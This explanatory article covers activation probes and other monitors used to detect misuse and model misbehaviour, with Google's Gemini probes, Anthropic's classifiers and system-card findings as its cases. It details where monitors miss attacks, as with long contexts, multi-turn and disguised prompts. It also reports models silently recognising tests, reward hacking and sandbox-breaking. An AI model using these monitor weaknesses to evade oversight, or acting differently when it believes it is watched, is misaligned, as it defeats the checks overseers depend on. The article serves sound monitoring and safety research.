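The less stable beliefs moved more, on average, in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. The combinations aren't independent, because all 12 models answered questions about the same statements. The evidence is therefore weaker than the same result from 36 independent coin tosses, which would give 30 or more heads about once in 29,000 tries. The 95% interval for the difference was wholly above zero in only 11 combinations and wholly below it in one. The median differences were also small, at 0.011 for cities, 0.026 for medicines and 0.022 for words. Stability seems to predict something about behaviour that confidence doesn't, but the effect is too small and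 uncertain to conclude much about a single belief.

The order of the scores is more trustworthy than their size. A second way of estimating the conditional probabilities ranked beliefs similarly in every combination but pushed most scores close to 1. A score of 0.85 therefore doesn't mean that a belief holds up in 85% of contexts, because the number depends on the estimator. A high score isn't always desirable either, since a false belief that no evidence can shift is also very stable.

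### What activations contain and what a model reports

In the self-rating study, researchers had no way to know the models' true states. They can avoid this problem by creating the state themselves. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* did this by adding the representation of a known concept to a model's activations and asking the model whether it noticed anything. In some settings, models detected the addition and named the concept correctly.

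*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) tests self-reports with a question that has a definite right answer. The model reads nine numbered sentences while a program adds the same vector to every token of one of them. The model must then identify the altered sentence, and random guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. On the same trials, a linear probe predicts the altered sentence from the activation at the last token before the model answers.

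All the training checkpoints of OLMo 3 32B are public, so the probe could be compared with the model's own answers as training progressed. After 8.4 billion tokens, early in training, the probe was 98.3% accurate while the model's answers were no better than guessing. In the finished base model, the probe reached 99.1% and the model 89.6%. The activations therefore contained the information before the model could report it.

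Such a gap depends heavily on the test. When the researchers added a vector of the same relative size at layer 6 instead of layer 0, the finished model's accuracy fell from 89.6% to 37.7%. The comparison also favours the probe, which was trained on 288 labelled trials, while the model had no examples in its prompt. And the vector was four times as long as a typical activation, a much cruder change than any in normal use.

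Even before the model was trained, the probe found the altered sentence in 37.2% of trials, compared with 11.3% when the labels were shuffled. In other networks with random weights, and with no question in the prompt, a probe was right 21.5% of the time after 256 further tokens of text. Attention carries a trace of the altered sentence forward even when the weights are random. A model that answers correctly may therefore be picking up an obvious trace, and Rubin and colleagues caution against treating success as a sign that the model could also explain its reasoning or judge its own reliability.

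The same distinction applies to the safety team's question about harm. If the model rates a dangerous request 2 out of 9, its activations may still contain a signal of danger. Even if the rating agrees with the probe, the model may have based it on the words of the request. To find out, the team could alter the activations to change the probe's reading, keep the text the same, and see whether the rating changes with the reading.

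## Using a reading on new inputs and in decisions

Suppose the harmfulness reading has passed all these tests, but only on short English requests and one version of the model. The safety team now wants to run it on live traffic, which includes other languages, conversations of 50 turns and entire code repositories. Developers will also keep training the model. The readout gives only a number, but the team has to decide what to do with each request, such as whether to send it to a reviewer.

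### What changes on new inputs

A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs researchers used to fit a method and the inputs they later apply it to. New inputs activate other features, and interference from those features can move every reading up or down, or spread the readings out. This can make a cut-off unreliable without changing the order in which the readings rank the inputs.

Suppose that harmless English requests have an average reading of 0 and harmful ones an average of 3, both with a standard deviation of 1, and that the team flags requests with readings above 2.5. It then catches 69% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.6% of harmless ones. If readings for Thai requests are all 0.6 lower, the AUC is still 0.98, as it is for English, but the team catches only 46% of harmful Thai requests. If instead the harmless readings have the same average but a standard deviation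 of 1.3, the share of harmless requests wrongly flagged rises from 0.6% to 2.7%.

Averaging over tokens dilutes a brief signal in a long input, while taking the highest value can cause many false alarms on long inputs. If each harmless token has a one in 100,000 chance of reading above the cut-off, and tokens are independent, the chance of a false alarm is 0.2% for a harmless 200-token request and 63% for a harmless 100,000-token file.

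Further training can rescale the activations or change the direction along which the model represents harm. If the direction changes, a probe fitted to the old version will be partly misaligned with it, even when the new model represents harm just as clearly.

### Testing for shift and drift

Holding out individual examples doesn't test for any of this, because examples from one dataset share a source, a style and often the same labellers. The team should instead leave out each dataset in turn, fitting the probe and choosing the cut-off on the others. With five datasets, the held-out AUCs might be 0.95, 0.93, 0.94, 0.92 and 0.71. The average of 0.89 describes none of them well, so the team should also report the worst result and the catch and false-alarm rates at the fixed cut-off.

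Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind separated their data in this way in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They took ordinary prompts for training from one Google product, and ordinary prompts for choosing cut-offs and testing from another. None of the prompts for choosing cut-offs involved coding, while all of the ordinary test prompts did.

Paired inputs can show which change makes the reading less reliable. To test the effect of language, the team can translate requests and compare the reading on each original with the reading on its translation. To test the effect of length, it can take the reading on a request alone, then with the request placed at the start, middle and end of a long harmless document.

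After each round of further training, the team should test its old probe on labelled requests in the new model and also fit a new probe. If only the new probe works, the model now encodes the information differently at that layer, and the team can switch probes. If both fail, a linear probe can no longer find the property at that layer, and the team has to look elsewhere. The team should also recompute the mean and standard deviation on the reference texts, since the old values were measured on the old model.

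Once the monitor is running, the team can track the mean and spread of its readings on a fixed set of reference texts and on live traffic. Because the reference texts never change, a shift in their readings points to a change in the model or the software. If only the live readings shift, that suggests people are sending different texts. With 100,000 requests a day, even trivial shifts will be statistically significant, so calculating how a shift affects the number of alarms is more useful than testing for significance. In the English example, a rise of 0.1 in the readings on harmless texts increases false alarms by about a third.

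The team can't tell from the mean reading whether the monitor has stopped catching harmful requests. If one request in 10,000 is harmful and the readings on harmful requests fall from 3 to 0, the mean drops by only 0.0003. To detect such a failure, the team needs a regular supply of new labelled examples.

### From a reading to an alarm

A higher cut-off produces fewer false alarms and more misses. AUC averages over all possible cut-offs, including many that nobody would use. In the English example, the AUC is 0.98, which sounds excellent:

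| False alarms among harmless requests | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|
| 25% | 99% |
| 1% | 75% |
| 0.01% | 24% |

Which row is acceptable depends on how common harmful requests are. Let $\pi$ be the share of requests that are harmful, $s$ the share of those that the monitor catches and $f$ the share of harmless requests that it flags. The share of alarms that are correct, known as precision, is

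$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}.$$

Suppose that one request in 10,000 is harmful and a better readout catches 99% of harmful requests. In a million requests, it catches 99 of the 100 harmful ones. With a 1% false-alarm rate, it also flags 9,999 harmless requests, so only 99 of 10,098 alarms, or about 1%, are correct. With a 0.01% rate, it flags about 100 harmless requests, and about half of the alarms are correct. If the readings follow the same bell curves as before, monitors with these two false-alarm rates have AUCs of about 0.9995 and 0.99999, a difference that someone comparing AUCs would hardly notice.

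An alarm that is usually wrong can still be useful if it only triggers a second check. If a second classifier flags 95% of the 99 harmful requests and 1% of the 9,999 harmless ones, about 94 correct alarms and 100 false ones remain. This assumes that the two classifiers make independent mistakes. If the second misclassifies the same harmless requests as the first, many more false alarms will remain.

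To choose a cut-off, the team also has to decide how bad each kind of error is. If a miss costs $C_{\text{miss}}$ and a false alarm costs $C_{\text{alarm}}$, the average cost per request is

$$\pi\,(1-s)\,C_{\text{miss}} + (1-\pi)\,f\,C_{\text{alarm}},$$

and the best cut-off is the one that makes this smallest. Blocking a user costs more than a second look by a classifier, so the same reading may need different cut-offs for different actions.

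Establishing a very low false-alarm rate also takes a lot of data. If a monitor raises no alarms on $n$ harmless requests, the 95% upper limit on its false-alarm rate is roughly $3/n$. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% therefore takes about 30,000 harmless requests with no alarms. The miss rate on live traffic is even harder to measure, because a random sample of 10,000 unflagged requests would probably contain no harmful ones.

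### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are hard to identify because defenders and students ask very similar questions. The probes read activations from one middle layer. The researchers trained most of them only on short prompts and conversations, but the tests included coding prompts padded with whole code repositories, averaging over 900,000 tokens. For comparison, they also asked Gemini models to classify the text.

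| Method | False alarms, short ordinary prompts | False alarms, long ordinary prompts | Missed, short attacks | Missed, long attacks | Missed, multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% |
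| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% |

The two linear probes were trained in the same way and differ mainly in how they combine tokens. They performed similarly on short prompts, but on long ones the first missed nearly every attack and the second flagged about one ordinary prompt in seven. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, also missed short attacks in long prompts. Training it on long prompts fixed this but took 22 times the resources. The selected probe takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and reports the highest average, so it did almost as well as the retrained attention probe without long training prompts.

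Multi-turn attacks, in which harmful intent emerges gradually, remained hard to detect even though the training data included some. The selected probe also flagged 6.7% of short, legitimate security questions. It missed 42% of disguised attacks, while Flash missed 21%. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, only about 1.3% of the probe's alarms would be correct at a 0.7% false-alarm rate, even on short prompts.

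Kramár and colleagues chose each cut-off by minimising a weighted error in which false alarms on ordinary prompts counted ten times as much as misses. This doesn't mean that they consider a false alarm worse than an attack. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, the formula above shows that a ratio of ten values one miss at about 1,000 false alarms. (The overall test errors in the paper match a ratio of 25, which would value a miss at about 400.)

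By that overall measure, Flash had an error of 2.04%, the selected probe 2.64% and the averaged linear probe 6.18%. Flash had the lowest error in the main results, although Kramár and colleagues write that one of their probes, which had an error of 2.50%, outperformed every language model. The uncertainty is wide enough that the order of the best methods could easily change. Probe design mattered much more than the random seed. Picking the best of 100 seeds on validation data lowered the test error by a median of only 0.3 percentage points.

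The probes' main advantage is that they cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model, because Gemini computes the activations anyway. The researchers therefore used the probe alone for clear cases and sent uncertain ones to Flash. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error rate than either method alone, and some combinations beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. Google has since put misuse probes informed by this work into production, but the error rates above come from test sets, not live traffic.

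### Anthropic's activation-based classifiers

Anthropic uses a similar arrangement to detect exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a linear probe that reads activations from all layers at every token as Claude writes its reply. During training, they averaged the probe's score over 16 tokens so that one odd token could not flag an exchange. When the score passes a cut-off, a separate language model scores the exchange, and a weighted average of the two scores determines whether the reply is stopped.

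For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 coordinates per layer, such a probe needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, arithmetic operations per token. A small language model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. The savings carry over to the whole system:

| System | Computing cost, relative to the previous generation | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 0.073% |
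| One classifier that reads whole exchanges | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two language-model classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a language-model classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues measured the last refusal rate in the table in December 2025 by running the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic without acting on its decisions. The probe forwarded about 5.5% of exchanges. They emphasise that the refusal rate is lower than the 0.38% in earlier published work, but the table also shows that two of their systems that use more compute refused slightly less often.

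A refusal rate of 0.05% is 500 refusals per million exchanges. Some of those refusals are correct, so this isn't the false-alarm rate. But if one exchange in 10,000 were harmful, there would be only 100 harmful exchanges per million, so at least 400 of the 500 refusals would be false alarms.

The probe alone was tested on about 7,000 exchanges from people hired to elicit harmful answers. With its cut-off set to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chats, it missed about 1.4%. It did almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 but flagged more harmless scientific requests. The probe's scores correlated less with that classifier's than the scores of two language-model classifiers did with each other, which helps explain why combining the probe with a language model worked better than combining two language models. Exchanges were cut off at 20,000 tokens, so the test doesn't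 show how the probe would handle inputs as long as Google's longest.

Anthropic also monitors for misuse without reading activations. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) add a short instruction after each reply, asking Claude to assess the conversation's safety. At a 1% false-positive rate, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. About 44% of flags would be correct if one conversation in 100 were potentially harmful, but fewer than 1% would be if the rate were one in 10,000. Because the stronger classifier supplied the labels, harmful conversations that it missed don't count against the method. The assessments include a priority score for human review, and Anthropic uses them as one layer among several.

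Probes can monitor for misconduct by the model as well as by its users. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect in real time when a model is cheating to get a high score on a task.

### Internal readings in system cards

Developers also use internal readings to judge their own safety tests. A model that recognises a test may behave differently than in ordinary use, and its output doesn't always reveal that it has recognised the test. Developers now often discuss this "evaluation awareness" in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks.

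Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* describes an early example from 2025. Anthropic found that features for ideas such as "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger during training and were active on staged emails meant to tempt the model into blackmail. With these features suppressed, the model said it was suspicious much less often and, in some cases, misbehaved more. Even then, it behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so Anthropic concluded that awareness of being tested accounted for only part of the improvement.

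The method has since become a regular part of Anthropic's assessments. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that for Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, Anthropic looked in the activations for unspoken awareness of being tested, then tested the effect of suppressing it. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words, revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested without saying so. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) checked these findings with other methods in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations seem to largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this awareness has had only modest effects on behaviour so far.

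A reading that separates tests from real use may be responding to invented companies, tidy plots or unusual formatting instead of the model's suspicion that it is being tested. Comparing the same transcript with and without a single clue that it is a test would help rule this out. Suppression experiments have a similar weakness, because a feature for suspicious content may also help a model recognise a real scam. Removing that feature could therefore change behaviour for reasons unrelated to being tested.

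Even an accurate reading of whether a model is aware of being tested wouldn't show which way to correct the test result. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reason about what a test is meant to check respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. If awareness simply made models behave better, we would expect them to respect warnings more often in the tests. Models that did better on the test still tended to do better in production, so the test remained useful for comparing them. The three approaches OpenAI describes there are fixed tests, observation of real use, and AI agents that try to provoke misbehaviour, and all of them assess behaviour rather than activations.

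Anthropic also uses internal readings as supporting evidence. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Its assessment combines interpretability with monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and outside testing.

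Anthropic expects to need internal readings more as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December), notes that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI has likewise reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's interpretability team has therefore shifted from trying to explain networks completely to work that can improve safety immediately or within 18 months. Lindsey argues that because written reasoning is becoming less useful as evidence, it is more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. The team also helps investigate incidents, which often means working out what a model was "thinking" when it acted.
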